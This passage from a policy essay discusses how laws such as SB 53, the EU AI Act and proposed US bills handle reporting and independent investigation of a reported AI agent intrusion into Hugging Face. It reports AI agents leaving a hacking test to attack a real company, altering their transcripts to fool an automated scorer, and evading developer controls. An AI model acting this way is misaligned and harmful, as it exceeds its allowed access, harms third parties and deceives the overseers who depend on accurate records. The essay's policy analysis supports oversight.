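At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examines the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 lists four kinds, and the laws in New York and Illinois use the same list. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other requires that a model used deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

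Arnold and Llerena thought it could be argued that the deception requirement was met. They also thought the incident probably wouldn't be excluded for happening during a test, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. METR's later discovery that agents had altered their transcripts strengthens the case for deception, although the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. Catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet. The law's definition mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, both of which happened, but it also requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

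A developer may need a long investigation to decide whether its model was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena object to making reporting depend on that information, since reporting is supposed to produce it. They would require short reports of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous capabilities or a security failure, and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. I find this persuasive for SB 53, whose report could be very short.

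### Models that nobody has released

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10^26 operations), whether or not the developer has released it. They can therefore cover an internal model, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Both also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

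The EU's rules are less suited to internal models. The AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the European market (amended text, Osborne Clarke, 2026). TNW notes that OpenAI could therefore argue that Article 55 didn't apply to its prototype. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Under NIS2, the SEC rule and the US critical-infrastructure rule, the duty to report depends on who suffered the incident. A hospital has the same duty to report a break-in whether the intruder is a released AI model, an unreleased one or a person. The rules therefore cover incidents involving unreleased models, but the victim may not know that one was involved.

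### What an independent investigator adds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents in other kinds of transport. It can subpoena documents and testimony and examine the wreckage. Manufacturers and airlines lend it their engineers, but it keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. It usually publishes a preliminary report after about 30 days, giving the known facts without a conclusion, and a final report with the probable cause after one to two years.

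The NTSB doesn't decide who is to blame. It can recommend changes but can't order them or fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Engineers can therefore explain a mistake with less fear that the board's report will be used against their employer in court. If the attorney general decides, after consulting the board's chair, that somebody probably caused an accident on purpose, the FBI takes the lead. That division would be awkward for AI incidents because intent is often the last thing investigators establish, so they would have to start work without knowing whether the case would end up with the police.

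The short preliminary report would be especially useful. Anthropic changed its first conclusion about its own models after 41 days, and an investigator who had initially published only the facts would have had less to retract. A report after 30 days would come too late for someone deciding whether to halt a system tonight, but it could help officials decide whether to lift a halt or extend it to other users of the model.

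From 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board did similar work on cyberattacks. Its members came from government and industry, and it could not issue subpoenas. It published three reports: one in 2022 on the Log4j software flaw, one in 2023 on the hacking group Lapsus$, and one in 2024 on Chinese hackers' theft of American officials' email from Microsoft's systems.

The Microsoft report shows how an outside investigator can help get a mistaken public explanation corrected. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how hackers had obtained a crucial digital key. It told the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct its public statement until the following March, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers got the key.

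In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. No federal board is known to have done the same job after the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena as writing that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent.

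### Proposals since July 2026

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body for serious AI incidents, modelled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts. METR had published its own proposal on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones.

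METR's investigators would look for the motives behind an agent's behaviour and for the training that produced them. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. METR was proposing what companies should allow, but a company can still refuse or set limits, as OpenAI did.

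Bills in Congress deal mainly with reporting, records and shutdown:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, before the intrusion, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from July, would require developers to maintain a kill switch, report incidents and preserve forensic records. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) adds that it also calls for a graduated government response, which resembles a staged halt.
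- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from September, would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The sponsor's office says the aim is for organisations to be able to see which agents are running on their own networks. That might save the engineer in the invented outage an hour.

Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again.

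Some officials are using their existing powers to investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the OpenAI intrusion. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. METR's president testified to the Senate on 30 September. These inquiries can obtain evidence that a company would prefer to keep private, but an attorney general looks for violations of the law, which gives the company a reason to say as little as possible.

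The EU may have the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and ask for access to its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. After the wiki report, a spokesperson said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI, but TNW doesn't mention any enforcement action.

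In Britain, AISI has the technical skill to investigate, but someone else would have to investigate an incident in which AISI was the operator, as it was in July.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

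### Objections and replies

Companies worry that reports will expose trade secrets or weaknesses they haven't fixed. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Investigators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. That risk is a reason to examine the most sensitive evidence on the company's premises. But secrecy rules can go too far, and Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws stop officials from passing what they learn to the federal agencies most able to act on it.

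A company may also fear that its report will become evidence against it. The Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, but their employees do, and an engineer who expects a prosecution will probably call a lawyer before talking to an investigator. Following the NTSB's example would help, but prosecutors would still need to be able to gather their own evidence, or a company could protect itself by telling the safety investigator everything.

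Few people know how to investigate these incidents, and many of them work for the companies involved. A body investigating AI incidents could borrow engineers from those companies, as the NTSB does in its investigations, and pay outside groups such as METR to do the remaining work. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents, so money may be less of a constraint than the shortage of qualified people. The borrowed engineers would know the systems best but also have the most reason to defend them, so the investigating body should write the conclusions.

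I think the most serious objection is that reporting rules may discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies attract more scrutiny if they volunteer information than if they stay quiet, and that a duty to report the results of a risk assessment encourages a company to do a poor one. They suggest setting minimum standards for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Lawmakers could also require developers to search their test transcripts regularly for signs that an agent had left the test. Anthropic did this voluntarily after OpenAI's announcement and found break-ins in transcripts it had stored for months. A duty to search would have revealed those cases sooner, which none of the reporting deadlines in the table could have done.
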